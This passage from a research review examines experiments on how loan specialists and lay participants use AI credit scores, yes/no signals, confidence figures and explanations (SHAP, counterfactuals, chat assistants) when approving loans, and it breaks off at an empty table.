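The cut-off for a yes/no signal has to be in the right place. If the designer knew a specialist's own view of each applicant, they could always choose a yes/no signal that beats the full score for a specialist who weighs the evidence wrongly. Designers normally don't know this, and Dreyfuss and Hoong show that the best single cut-off is then close to the score at which someone who had only the AI's prediction would be indifferent between approving and rejecting. Their proof requires that small changes in the cut-off hardly affect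 who follows the signal, and that those who do follow it have not formed unusually favorable or unfavorable views of the applicants.

With equal bonuses, that cut-off is 50%. A 30% cut-off gives a yes to applicants with scores of 40%, whom participants should reject, and a 70% cut-off gives a no to applicants with scores of 60%, whom they should approve. Despite the poor result for the 70% signal, a high cut-off can be right for lenders. By the same reasoning, the cut-off for a loan that breaks even at a default risk of 20% would be a repayment score of 80%.

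This matters because many lenders already use simplified scores. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy mortgages from American lenders, provide underwriting software that sorts applications into categories such as "Approve/Eligible" and "Refer". A badly placed boundary between categories could cancel the benefit of simplifying the scores.

### How well the explanation fits the results

Most participants approved applicants when their own final estimate was above 50% and rejected them when it was below, so their mistakes came mainly from their estimates rather than from confusion about when to approve. With the full score, they relied too much on their first impressions when deciding. With the 50% signal, they generally followed the AI when their first estimate was between about 40% and 90%, and otherwise tended to stick with their own view.

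Neither kind of AI output helped much when participants started out pessimistic, with a first estimate of 33% or less. They were right 58% or 59% of the time whether they saw no AI output, the full score or the 50% signal. When their first estimate was between 34% and 66%, the signal raised accuracy from 64.9% to 72.8%, while the full score raised it only to 66.2%.

These results fit the theory, but the signal may also have helped simply because "above 50" is effectively a recommendation, while people shown a score of 58% have to work out what to do with it. Showing some participants both the score and the signal would have helped to separate the two explanations, but no condition did this. Graeber, Roth and Sammon propose in *Coarse categories in a complex world* that people rely more on broad categories when a decision is harder, because categories are easier to combine with other information.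 They study stock market reactions to company earnings, but their idea would also fit the faster decisions with the 50% signal.

Simplified scores don't help in every setting. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that simplifying an AI's predictions was no better than showing them in full when people recruited through Prolific used the AI to check facts. They simplified the predictions by replacing each score with the average for its range, so people still had a number to interpret. That might explain the different result, but so might the different task or the participants' lack of professional experience.

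### What participants chose to see

At the end of the experiment, participants chose what help they wanted for two more decisions. Sixty-nine chose the full score, 45 chose a yes/no signal with a cut-off they could set themselves, and 35 chose no AI, so slightly more than half turned down the full score.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also asked participants how much of the 10-cent bonus they would give up per decision for each kind of help. They then carried out one randomly chosen offer, which gave participants a reason to answer honestly.

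| Participant's choice | Would give up for yes/no signal | Would give up for full score |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.8 cents | −0.2 cents |
| Yes/no signal | 3.8 cents | 2.4 cents |
| Full score | 3.1 cents | 2.5 cents |

The negative figure means people who chose no AI would, on average, have needed a small payment to use the full score. Strangely, those who chose the full score were willing to give up more for the yes/no signal. This inconsistency makes it hard to treat the choices or the prices as precise measures of what people wanted.

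The prices were also much higher than the help was worth. The 50% signal raised accuracy by 6 points compared with no AI, which added only 0.6 cents to the expected bonus per decision. Even following the AI perfectly would have added just 1.4 cents. Participants may have overestimated how much the AI would help or paid to save effort. With only two decisions left, they also had little reason to think carefully about the price.

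The people who chose no AI were 47 years old on average, compared with 42 for those who chose the signal and 44 for those who chose the full score. Of those who chose no AI, 40% had never used AI before, compared with 22% of the signal group and 17% of the full-score group. Among participants who had earned the most in the condition without AI, 57% chose no AI, so some may have known what worked for them. But each condition had only ten decisions, and people who ignore the AI will not earn more by having it.

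Many participants who wanted a yes/no signal set the cut-off above 50%. Dreyfuss and Hoong suggest that lenders train their staff to look for clearly good applicants. A high cut-off would also make sense in the participants' normal jobs, where a default usually costs more than a lost customer.

### Who benefited from the signal

Dreyfuss and Hoong report larger benefits for men, less experienced people and those who believed they had less private information. To measure that belief, they asked participants how many of 100 decisions they would get right with both the application and the score, and how many with the score alone. The difference between the two answers shows how much participants thought their own reading of the application added.

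| Group | Correct with no AI | Correct with 50% signal | Gain in points | Gain after adjusting for applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 65.3% | 75.1% | 9.8 | 9.5 |
| Women | 69.7% | 74.8% | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| Less experienced | 67.4% | 73.6% | 6.2 | 7.2 |
| More experienced | 68.5% | 76.8% | 8.3 | 3.7 |
| Believed they had less private information | 67.8% | 76.3% | 8.5 | 7.4 |
| Believed they had more private information | 68.0% | 73.5% | 5.6 | 4.2 |

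Men gained more than women on both measures, and the adjusted difference is statistically significant. Dreyfuss and Hoong interpret this as a sign that men were more willing to use the AI, and say that men and women were about equally accurate without it. But in the unadjusted figures, women were more than 4 points ahead without the AI, and the two groups were almost equal when they saw its signal. Men may have gained more partly because they had more room to improve.

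The evidence on experience is weaker. Less experienced people gained more after the adjustment but less before it, and the adjusted difference is not significant. People who thought they had little private information gained more on both measures, which makes sense if they were more willing to follow the AI, but this difference could also be due to chance. The analysis compared groups on ten traits, and even if none of them mattered, ten independent tests would have about a 40% chance of producing at least one significant result.

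If people respond differently, a lender could give each employee a different cut-off. Dreyfuss and Hoong used participants' past decisions to estimate how each person weighed the AI's output against their own view. Under their model, 55% of participants would stay on the 50% cut-off, 30% would move to 70% and 15% would move to 30%. The model predicts that this would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points, but this prediction is based on only ten decisions per person in each condition.

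In *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025) registered a second experiment to test personal cut-offs on 200 to 300 loan specialists. Half would get a cut-off chosen from their earlier decisions, a quarter would get the 50% signal, and a quarter would get whichever kind of AI output had worked best on average in the first stage. They planned to finish in June 2025, but the registry entry lists the trial as ongoing and gives no results. In an October talk also titled *Calibrated Coarsening*, Hoong (2025) still mentioned only the model's predicted benefits.

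### When the loan officer knows more than the AI

The participants in this experiment had no private information, so overriding the AI's recommendation at the 50% cut-off was on average a mistake. Anything that made them follow that recommendation more often would have improved their results. The experiment can't show whether a yes/no signal also helps people decide when to override the AI.

The full score can be much more valuable than a yes or no when a loan officer has private information. Suppose she knows that an applicant has just signed a permanent job contract, and that this triples the odds of repayment. If the AI's score gives a 45% chance of repayment, the odds rise from 0.82 to 2.45, which is a 71% chance. If the score gives a 10% chance, it rises only to 25%. With a 50% cut-off, the officer should override the AI in the first case but not in the second. If she sees only a no,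 she can't tell the two cases apart.

Dreyfuss and Hoong argue that people will have useful private information less often as AI systems draw on more data. The lender that Chen and colleagues studied is a useful test, because its AI uses about 20,000 variables. Private information still seemed to help officers there improve slightly on the AI's recommendations, so even an AI with that much data can apparently miss something a borrower mentions in an interview.

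Dreyfuss and Hoong say they are running further experiments in which participants have information, such as interviews, that the AI lacks. Su et al. (2025), in *Humans + AI in Commercial Banking*, planned a trial at a bank from September 2025 to September 2026, which could provide evidence from real lending. A random group of loan officers would use an AI assistant trained on the bank's past loans, while the others worked without it. Su et al. want to find out whether officers follow the assistant's risk assessments when they are accurate and ignore them when they are not.

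## Early peer-to-peer lending experiments, 2019 to 2022

The loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment never saw an explanation of the AI's scores. Researchers had begun testing the effect of explanations several years earlier, using ordinary people and peer-to-peer loans, which individuals make to strangers through a website. These loans were convenient to study because amateurs make such lending decisions in real life and LendingClub published records showing which of its borrowers had repaid.

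### Scores with and without reasons

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), Green and Chen asked 732 Americans from Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate how likely loan applicants were to default. Each participant read short profiles of 40 applicants and rated each applicant's risk from 0% to 100% in steps of ten, but did not decide whether to lend. The applicants came from a sample of 300 LendingClub loans, 26% of which had ended in default. Each profile gave seven facts, such as income, credit score and interest rate, and the AI used the same seven.

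Green and Chen randomly assigned participants to six groups. In three of them, 112 people saw no AI score, 124 saw the score alone, and 123 saw the score with an explanation naming the facts that had noticeably raised or lowered it. The explanation was partly meant to stop people from counting the same fact twice. For example, if the AI gives an applicant a 40% risk partly because the interest rate is high, someone who notices the high rate and raises the estimate to 50% has counted the rate twice.

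Of the other three groups, one found the AI's score already filled in as their answer, one made their own estimate and then revised that estimate after seeing the score, and one learned after each prediction whether the applicant had defaulted.

Green and Chen measured accuracy as 1 − (prediction − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. A prediction of 30% scores 0.91 if the borrower repays and 0.51 if the borrower defaults. Participants received a bonus of up to 5 cents per prediction, proportional to this score.

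| What participants saw | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No AI score | 0.757 |
| AI score | 0.802 |
| AI score after making their own estimate | 0.813 |
| AI score, then the loan's outcome | 0.779 |
| The AI by itself | 0.823 |

Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy compared with the score alone. The averages for the whole experiment imply a combined accuracy of about 0.80 for the explanation group and the group with pre-filled answers, almost the same as for people who saw only the score.

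Participants had little room to improve. Answering 30% for every applicant would have reached about 0.806, slightly more than the people who saw the AI's score achieved. Matching the AI would have earned those people only about 4 cents more over 40 predictions, so they had little reason to study an explanation. Still, the experiment was large enough to detect the gain of 0.011 from making an estimate first, so it would probably have detected a similar gain from explanations.

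People who estimated before seeing the AI's score for each applicant also made better first estimates. These averaged 0.799, compared with 0.757 in the group that never saw any scores, apparently because the participants had learned from the AI's scores for earlier applicants. This complicates two-stage experiments, because a participant's first answer may already reflect the AI's influence.

### Judging the AI's accuracy

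At the end of the experiment, Green and Chen asked participants to rate their confidence in their own decisions and the algorithm's accuracy on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant had seen a different set of 40 applicants, so the algorithm had done better for some than for others. Participants who had seen it do better didn't rate it as more accurate in any group, and in two groups they rated it as less accurate. Participants' confidence was no better a guide to their own accuracy, and explanations didn't improve either judgment.

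This was a hard test because most participants never found out which applicants defaulted, and the AI's performance varied only because each person happened to see a different set of 40 applicants. Someone could reasonably have given the AI the same rating regardless of those differences. The failure is more telling in the group that learned the outcomes, since they had some evidence to go on, although they too gave a rating rather than a percentage estimate.

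The explanation group did better on reliance, which Green and Chen measured by comparing each prediction with the average prediction for the same applicant by people who saw no score. If those people said 40%, the AI said 20%, and a participant said 25%, the participant had moved three-quarters of the way to the AI's score. On loans, participants who saw explanations moved further towards the AI's score when it was closer to the actual outcome (p = 0.006).

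This was the only such result among ten tests, which covered five ways of presenting the score in each of two tasks. The other task was to predict whether criminal defendants would miss their trial or be arrested again if released. In that task, people with explanations relied on the AI less when its scores were better. Ten independent tests would produce at least one p-value as low as 0.006 about 6% of the time by chance, so the loan result deserves a follow-up but is not strong evidence that explanations helped people use the score selectively.

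### Adding experts' knowledge of lending

Dikmen and Burns (2022), in *The effects of domain knowledge on trust in explainable AI*, suspected that amateurs can't make much use of an explanation if they don't know what the facts in it mean for a loan. In a peer-to-peer lending simulator, non-experts invested money with the help of an AI assistant, and some of them also had access to domain knowledge that expert decision-makers had identified. This knowledge concerned lending in general rather than how the AI reached a prediction, so it was not strictly an explanation, but it could help people notice when a prediction made little sense.

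Participants with this knowledge relied less on the assistant when it was wrong and reported trusting it less. Their overall investing performance was no different.

People may have avoided more bad advice without investing any better because they also rejected a little more good advice. Suppose the AI is right on 16 of 20 loans. Without expert knowledge, a participant follows 14 of the 16 right recommendations and 3 of the 4 wrong ones, and gets 14 + 1 = 15 loans right. With expert knowledge, she follows 13 right recommendations and 2 wrong ones, and gets 13 + 2 = 15. Her reliance on wrong recommendations falls by 25 percentage points, from 75% to 50%, while her reliance on right ones falls by only about 6. An experiment could easily miss the smaller change, but it cancels the benefit because right recommendations are four times as common.

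Investment returns are also a noisy measure of performance, because a single large default can wipe out the gain from avoiding several small mistakes. And when people choose among several loans or decide how much to invest, they may reject a bad recommendation and still make a bad choice.

The drop in stated trust could mean either that people who had trusted the assistant too much became more realistic or that they became suspicious of all its advice.

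*A Cognitive Work Analysis Approach to Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Dikmen's doctoral thesis from the same year, describes a very similar experiment with 60 people. One group saw the expert knowledge on a separate display, another saw it built into the AI assistant, and a third didn't see it. As in the article, those who had it relied less on the AI when it was wrong, but this time they also performed better, and their perceptions of the AI changed little. With roughly 20 people per condition, the results on performance and trust could easily depend on luck or on the choice of measure.

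### Showing the expected profit or loss

An AI can also show the outcome it predicts for each choice. For a hypothetical applicant, it might predict a loss of $700 if the participant lends and no gain or loss otherwise, and therefore recommend refusing the loan. Jakubik, Schöffer and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*, treat these predicted outcomes as an explanation because they show why the AI recommends one option over the other. Unlike feature attribution, they don't show which facts about the applicant mattered.

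Jakubik and colleagues ran a pilot study with 121 people from Prolific, with no lending experience required. After three practice loans, participants decided whether to lend to 12 applicants, each described by six facts, with the AI's recommendation already on the screen. The recommendation was right for eight applicants and wrong for four, two of whom it wrongly favored and two of whom it wrongly rejected. Participants earned 4 cents for each correct decision. A decision counted as correct if it matched the option favored by estimated returns, rather than what the borrower actually did.

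One group saw only the recommendation, and another also saw the predicted outcomes. A third group saw how much weight the AI gave each fact, as percentages adding up to 100%.

| What participants saw | Followed right recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 79.9% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| With predicted outcomes | 83.8% | 70.9% | 65.5% |
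| With importance of each fact | 81.6% | 62.5% | 66.9% |

People in every group followed right recommendations more often than wrong ones, so they had some ability to tell them apart. The gap was about 18 percentage points for people who saw only the recommendation and 13 for those who saw predicted outcomes. Over 12 loans, the average person who saw predicted outcomes followed about 0.3 more right recommendations and 0.4 more wrong ones than the average person who saw only the recommendation. These differences nearly cancelled out, so accuracy hardly changed.

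The most accurate group got 66.9% of its decisions right, compared with the 66.7% it would have reached by always following the AI. Participants who saw only the recommendation overrode an average of 1.5 wrong recommendations and 1.6 right ones.

The importance percentages were unlikely to help because they described the AI's model as a whole. They were the same for every applicant, so people couldn't use them to tell which recommendations were wrong. Their failure is weak evidence about whether SHAP or other methods that explain an individual borrower's score would help.

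Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues later warned that two interventions can have the same effect on accuracy even if one makes people override the AI more and the other less. These two lending experiments roughly fit that pattern. Expert knowledge made people follow bad advice less often, predicted outcomes seemed to make them follow it more often, and neither changed overall performance.

### Is loss aversion the reason?

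Jakubik and colleagues had expected people to react more strongly to predicted losses than to predicted profits. They based this on prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of decisions under risk, in which people feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. A person who sees "lose $700" should then be especially reluctant to lend, even if the application looks sound.

When the AI predicted a loss and recommended refusing the loan, people who could see the prediction followed the recommendation 80.6% of the time, compared with 70.7% for those who saw only the recommendation and 68.4% for those who saw the importance percentages. When the AI predicted a profit, the groups behaved similarly.

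But people don't need to be loss-averse to behave this way. The group without explanations didn't know whether the AI predicted a loss of $7 or $700. Even someone who cares equally about gains and losses would have more reason to refuse the loan after learning that the predicted loss was large. The participants also had no money of their own at stake, so any loss aversion must have come from imagining the lender's loss. A better test for loss aversion would describe the same prediction to some people as a loss from lending and to others as a saving from refusing. It would also compare predicted losses and profits of the same size.

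The pilot was also too small to establish that the effect exists. The increase in over-reliance from 62.0% to 70.9% had a p-value of 0.14, and given the spread of the answers, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of about 19. The difference between the groups in predicted losses had a p-value of 0.08. Jakubik and colleagues call their findings preliminary and say they need a larger study.

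If the effect is real, it might not be bad for a lender, since defaults usually cost more than lost customers. The pilot's accuracy figures don't reflect this difference in cost because they count both kinds of error equally.

### What the experiments left untested

The 2019 experiment measured predictions, but better predictions don't always lead to better decisions. Green and Chen (2021) showed this in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, a study of 1,100 lay people and imaginary government loans for home improvements. Some participants predicted the risk of default, while others decided whether to approve the loan.

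Seeing the AI's score lowered the average predicted risk from 38.5% to 24.3% and raised the accuracy of predictions from 0.75 to 0.83. Yet people rejected about as many applicants as before, and the share of decisions that matched the outcome fell from 72.2% to 70.5%. The score seems to have made people more cautious about any level of risk. When they thought an applicant had a 30% risk, the estimated chance of rejection was 8.7% without the score and 18.8% with it.

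Some of the apparent mistakes may have been deliberate, because the instructions described aims besides avoiding defaults, and only the people making predictions earned a bonus for accuracy. The experiment also had no condition with explanations, so it could not show whether explaining the score would reduce or increase this extra caution.

None of these experiments involved professional lenders. In the 2019 study and the pilot, participants also had no private information about the applicants, so they couldn't use an explanation to check whether the AI had missed something they knew. Everyone who received an explanation in those two studies also received the AI's score or recommendation, so neither study could show how an explanation alone would affect someone's view of an applicant.

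## Four kinds of explanation compared in one loan task

The early lending experiments each tested one or two kinds of explanation, so disappointing results might only have reflected a poor choice of explanation. *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users’ decisions* (Cau and Spano, 2025) compared four kinds in the same task. The study recruited 288 people through Prolific, half of them women, with an average age of 32. On average, participants rated their lending experience at 1.8 on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (highly experienced).

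### Six screens for the same applicant

Suppose Maria earns $2,600 a month and wants to borrow $150,000, and the AI recommends rejecting her. Each participant used one of six screens throughout the experiment, with about 48 people per screen.

| Screen | What a participant would see about Maria |
|---|---|
| No AI | Eleven facts from her application |
| AI only | The same facts, plus "Reject", 72% confidence in this prediction and 83% accuracy on test loans |
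| Example-based | All of the above, plus the three most similar past applicants and the AI's recommendation for each |
| Feature-based | The AI output, plus SHAP bars: loan size and income push towards rejection, credit history towards approval |
| Rule-based | The AI output, plus a rule: "income below $3,000 and loan above $130,000: reject", with 96% precision and 8% coverage |
| Counterfactual | The AI output, plus three altered Marias whom the AI would approve, such as one borrowing $120,000 |

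The example-based screen showed what the AI recommended for similar applicants but not what happened to them, so it couldn't show whether the AI had been right. The 96% precision means that the AI gives the same recommendation to 96% of applicants who fit the rule, not that the recommendation has a 96% chance of being right.

Cau and Spano trained the AI on a public table of 614 loan requests. The table records whether each request was approved, not whether the borrower repaid. A decision therefore counted as correct if it matched the earlier lending decision, and the experiment can't show how much money participants' errors would have cost.

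Participants first judged eight practice loans and learned the right answer after each one. They then judged eight more without feedback, earning £0.12 for every correct decision. They saw the application and the AI's output together and decided once. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which also used loan applications with eleven facts, had people make a first decision without the AI. Cau and Spano counted a participant as relying on the AI if the decision matched its recommendation. They measured mental effort by asking how difficult each decision was, from 1 (very easy) to 7 (very difficult). They didn't ask participants how much they trusted the AI or how often they thought it was right.

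### Confidence that pointed the wrong way

The AI was right on only five of the eight main loans, despite its advertised accuracy of 83%. Cau and Spano deliberately included extra errors to see whether people would rely on the AI too much. The mix also made the AI's confidence misleading: it was right on two of the four high-confidence loans and three of the four low-confidence ones. These are the results for the 240 participants who saw the AI's output:

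| AI's confidence | Recommendation | Right answer | Followed the AI | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Approve | Approve | 90.4% | 3.1 |
| High | Reject | Reject | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| High | Approve | Reject | 85.4% | 3.3 |
| High | Reject | Approve | 72.9% | 3.4 |
| Low | Approve | Reject | 72.1% | 3.5 |
| Low | Approve | Approve | 71.2% | 3.8 |
| Low | Approve | Approve | 56.2% | 3.7 |
| Low | Reject | Reject | 44.2% | 3.8 |

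On average across these figures, participants followed 77% of wrong recommendations and 70% of right ones. They made the correct decision 52% of the time, which is barely better than chance and below the 62.5% they would have reached by always following the AI. They approved 57% of the applicants they should have rejected and rejected 39% of those they should have approved.

The confidence figure was also a poor guide because its low values understated how often the AI was right. Cau and Spano derived the figure from entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and the low values ranged from 9% to 43%. On a yes-or-no question, a recommendation with a 43% chance of being right is less likely to be right than its opposite, so anyone who took these percentages literally would have rejected a lot of good advice. The AI got 83% of all test loans right, and about half of those loans had confidence below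 44%. Even if every error fell in that half, the AI was still right on about two-thirds of it.

### Displayed confidence compared with explanations

Participants followed 84% of high-confidence recommendations and 61% of low-confidence ones. In Cau and Spano's statistical model, high confidence multiplied the odds of following the AI by about 3.4. High confidence also lowered the difficulty rating by 0.41 points. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* similarly found, outside lending, that people felt surer of their decisions when the AI's certainty was high, but explanations made no difference to how sure they felt.

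It isn't clear how much of the 23-point gap in reliance came from showing people the model's confidence. A model tends to be confident when the facts about an applicant all point the same way, and people might agree with it on those loans even without seeing its output. Every group that saw a recommendation also saw its confidence, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. The experiment also used only four loans of each kind, and its statistical model allowed for differences between participants but not between loans.

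Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, isolated the confidence figure more cleanly. Their 200 participants watched moving colored dots and judged whether an AI had correctly named the most common color. The colors were in fact equally common, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. On average, participants' starting beliefs roughly followed

log(*v*/(1 − *v*)) = 0.60 + 0.69 × log(*c*/(1 − *c*)),

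where *c* is the confidence shown and *v* is how often people expect the AI to be right. If the AI shows 80% confidence, this gives 83%. If it shows 43%, people still expect it to be right about 60% of the time. That could help explain why Cau and Spano's participants followed so many low-confidence recommendations.

For one group in the dot experiment, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong. These participants received feedback after every round, and the share of the AI's answers they judged correctly rose from 42% in the first ten rounds to 69% in the last ten of 50. Even so, 44% of them never properly learned the pattern, compared with less than 15% in the other groups. Cau and Spano's participants had only eight practice loans and a much weaker pattern to learn from, so few of them were likely to have learned to discount the AI's confidence.

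Better confidence figures alone may not improve decisions either. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which people followed high-confidence recommendations more often, but their decisions didn't improve. The participants also struggled with cases that were hard for the AI, so knowing when to doubt it didn't help them find the right answer.

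A later analysis, *The Explanation Scope Does not Fit all* (Cau and Spano, 2025), compared the effects of confidence and explanations on correct decisions. It combined the feature-based and rule-based loan groups with participants from a similar hiring experiment, and included only cases where the AI was right. High confidence multiplied the odds of a correct decision by 2.83. A feature-based explanation multiplied them by 1.46 compared with a rule or a general summary of the model (p = 0.03). The figures imply that, for a low-confidence recommendation, a feature-based explanation raised the share of correct decisions from about 49% to 59%. For a high-confidence recommendation without that explanation, the implied share was about 73%.

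This suggests that confidence matters more than the explanation, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. Participants got their explanation at random, while the high- and low-confidence cases differed in ways other than confidence. The AI was right in all these cases, so a higher score only means that people followed it more.

### Which results for explanations held up

Cau and Spano predicted that feature-based explanations would lead to the most accurate decisions, but the results didn't support this. Because they were testing several hypotheses, they required a p-value below 0.01 for these comparisons instead of the usual 0.05.

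| Comparison | Estimated effect | p-value | Met the 0.01 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence, on following the AI | Odds × 3.4 | Below 0.01 | Yes |
| High confidence, on difficulty | −0.41 points | Below 0.01 | Yes |
| Feature-based explanation, on accuracy | Odds × 1.4 | 0.035 | No |
| Counterfactual explanation, on accuracy | Odds × 1.5 | 0.015 | No |

For someone who would otherwise get half the loans right, multiplying the odds by 1.5 would raise accuracy to about 60%, a useful gain if it were real. But when Cau and Spano compared every pair of groups, they found no significant differences in accuracy, so they have no firm evidence that any of the four explanations improved on the AI's output alone or that one was better than another. With groups this small, an explanation had to change accuracy by about 10 percentage points to reach statistical significance, so the experiment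 could easily have missed a smaller benefit.

Cau and Spano also ran an unplanned analysis that separated loans where the AI was right from those where it was wrong. The effect of counterfactual explanations on accuracy was 0.87 in log-odds, with an adjustment of −0.84 for loans where the AI was right. In a standard model of this kind, 0.87 is the effect when the AI is wrong, and the effect when it is right is 0.87 − 0.84 = 0.03, or almost nothing. Cau and Spano interpret the negative adjustment as a sign that counterfactuals sometimes confuse people when the AI is right, but an effect near zero would not show that.

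On that reading, counterfactuals helped people reject bad recommendations without making them reject good ones. An effect of 0.87 would raise the share of wrong recommendations someone overrides from 20% to about 37%. Cau and Spano also report that counterfactuals increased reliance when the AI was right, but that figure again measures a difference between right and wrong recommendations, so it could arise simply because fewer people followed the wrong ones.

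This is what a good explanation should do, but the evidence for it is weak. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations. The unplanned analyses also covered four kinds of explanation, three outcomes and two ways of dividing the loans, which gave at least 24 chances to find an effect. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested written explanations of AI advice and found a different pattern. The explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%, but people overrode wrong advice about as often as before.

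Participants found counterfactuals harder to understand than feature-based explanations, so a lender that asked its staff which screen was clearest might choose the wrong one. One participant called the counterfactual explanation "very helpful but hard to trust" because they didn't know how the AI worked. Ten of those who saw SHAP bars wanted to know more about where the weights came from.

Participants' rankings of what influenced their decisions are also hard to interpret. Those who saw an explanation ranked the applicant's facts first, the explanation second and the AI's information (its prediction, confidence and accuracy) last. Yet they ranked the AI's information above the explanation on high-confidence loans, and the two about equally on low-confidence loans. Everyone saw four loans of each kind, so the overall ranking is hard to reconcile with the other two.

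### Need for cognition

People who enjoy hard thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition, might study an explanation more carefully and get more out of it. Cau and Spano measured this trait by asking participants how well six statements described them, including "I would prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun". They split participants at the middle score into 143 people with low need for cognition and 145 with high.

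Among participants who saw explanations, those who enjoy thinking more and those who enjoy it less were about equally accurate (p = 0.78) and found the decisions about equally difficult (p = 0.47). With the margin of error, those who enjoy thinking more could be anywhere from roughly 4 percentage points less accurate to 6 points more accurate, which rules out a large advantage. The result was the same when the analysis used the full range of scores instead of dividing people at the middle, which can separate people with almost identical scores. Cau and Spano suggest the task may have been too complex for the trait to matter.

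Their later analysis did find a difference when the AI was wrong and had low confidence. Compared with a rule or general summary, feature-based explanations made people with low need for cognition less likely to copy the error and people with high need for cognition more likely to copy it. Perhaps people who think harder about an explanation also find more reasons to accept it.

That result comes from 133 decisions, with a p-value of 0.041, and the paper's figures for it are inconsistent. The text says copying fell from 28% to 11% among people with low need for cognition, but the coefficients in the paper's table imply a fall from about 81% to 62%. The higher figures fit better with the original loan experiment, where 72% of participants followed the one wrong, low-confidence recommendation. The evidence is still too weak for a lender to choose explanations based on its employees' personalities.

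### From lay participants to loan officers

*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) distinguishes studies of lay people doing simulated tasks from studies of experts doing real ones. Cau and Spano's experiment is of the first kind, and they advise caution in applying its findings to experts. Participants took 18 minutes on average to judge 16 loans and answer several questionnaires, and could earn at most £0.96 in bonuses. These conditions are enough to test whether a screen influences a quick decision by someone new to lending.

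The response to confidence seems the most likely to carry over to professionals. Dreyfuss and Hoong's loan specialists also followed the AI more when its score was clearly high or low, although those loans may also have been easier to judge. Professionals may still be harder to influence overall, because an officer with years of experience may start out much surer than someone who has never approved a loan. In their puzzle experiment, Cohen and colleagues found that the odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer fell by about 42% for each extra point of confidence in a person's first answer.

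How professionals would respond to the explanations is harder to predict. A loan officer might know that borrowing $30,000 less would hardly make Maria a safer borrower, and so reject a bad recommendation that a lay participant would accept. But she might also ignore the explanation because she has already made up her mind. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* found that experts in its loan game tended to value technical detail and information about the model's reliability, while novices preferred narratives and examples. These were stated preferences, so they don't show which explanation would help either group catch the AI's mistakes.

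## Explanation dashboards and chat assistants in loan approval

Cau and Spano's participants each saw only one kind of explanation, so someone looking at SHAP bars couldn't also ask what would have changed the AI's recommendation. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (XAI is short for explainable AI) offered people five kinds at once, on a dashboard or through a chat assistant. The researchers expected the chat in particular to help people understand the AI and recognize when to follow it. People with explanations followed the AI more, even when its advice was wrong.

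### Five groups and ten loans

The 306 participants came from Prolific and were 32 years old on average. Each first judged alone whether ten applicants were creditworthy, then saw the AI's advice and could change their answers. They also named the three facts that had influenced them most.

One group saw only the AI's advice, while the other four could also look into the reasons for it. Suppose the AI judges an applicant named Omar not creditworthy. Besides SHAP bars and a counterfactual, participants could see a decision path of the steps that led to the advice, such as "no credit history, then income below $4,000". They could also edit Omar's details to see what the AI would predict, or open a chart of how one fact, such as the loan amount, affects its predictions in general.

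The dashboard had a tab for each of these. The basic chat assistant offered the same explanations through buttons and menus. A tailored version also brought up the three facts the participant had named. For example, it showed someone who had named income how much income affected the AI's output. The last version ran on GPT-4, now several generations old, and wrote its own answers to typed questions. The researchers added the GPT-4 group later, so they didn't assign people to it at random alongside the other four.

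The AI was right about seven of the ten applicants. It favored one bad applicant and rejected two good ones. The applications seem to come from the same public table that Cau and Spano used, so the right answer is again the lender's past decision. In a pilot, 20 people without AI got about 60% of the answers right.

Participants earned £4, plus 5p for each correct decision. The researchers expected the task to take 30 minutes, but the GPT-4 group took 62 on average, so its members earned about £4 an hour. The researchers excluded 107 of the 352 people recruited for the first four groups because of failed attention checks or missing data. If longer tasks made people more likely to fail a check, the groups may not be fully comparable after these exclusions.

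### More agreement, whether the AI was right or wrong

In the table, under-reliance is the share of cases in which participants kept a wrong first answer even though the AI was right. Over-reliance is the share in which they gave up a right first answer for the AI's wrong one.

| What participants saw | Average minutes | Final decision matched the AI | Under-reliance | Over-reliance | Correct decisions |
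|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 22 | 74% | 65% | 43% | 62% |
| Dashboard | 34 | 86% | 50% | 71% | 65% |
| Basic chat | 52 | 89% | 40% | 77% | 67% |
| Tailored chat | 45 | 85% | 48% | 74% | 64% |
| GPT-4 chat | 62 | 89% | 52% | 89% | 63% |

Compared with the advice-only group, all four explanation groups followed the AI more often and over-relied on it more, and these differences are statistically significant. The GPT-4 group also over-relied significantly more than the dashboard group. The evidence that explanations reduced under-reliance is weaker. Only the basic chat group clearly differed from the advice-only group, and the overall test (p = 0.026) missed the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set to account for testing several hypotheses.

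Accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.059). The basic chat group scored 5 points higher than the group that saw only the AI's advice. Taken by itself, that lead is compatible with a true gain of roughly 1 to 9 points, but it was the best result among four explanation groups. No group reached the 70% accuracy that participants would have achieved by always following the AI.

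The over-reliance figures rest on very few loans per person, because the AI made only three mistakes and participants' first answers were often wrong too. But because the AI was right on seven loans, average agreement and accuracy can be used to calculate how often each group ended up following right and wrong advice. People in the advice-only group matched the AI on 7.4 loans and got 6.2 right on average, so they must have followed 5.3 of the seven right recommendations and 2.1 of the three wrong ones.

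| What participants saw | Followed right recommendations | Followed wrong recommendations |
|---|---|---|
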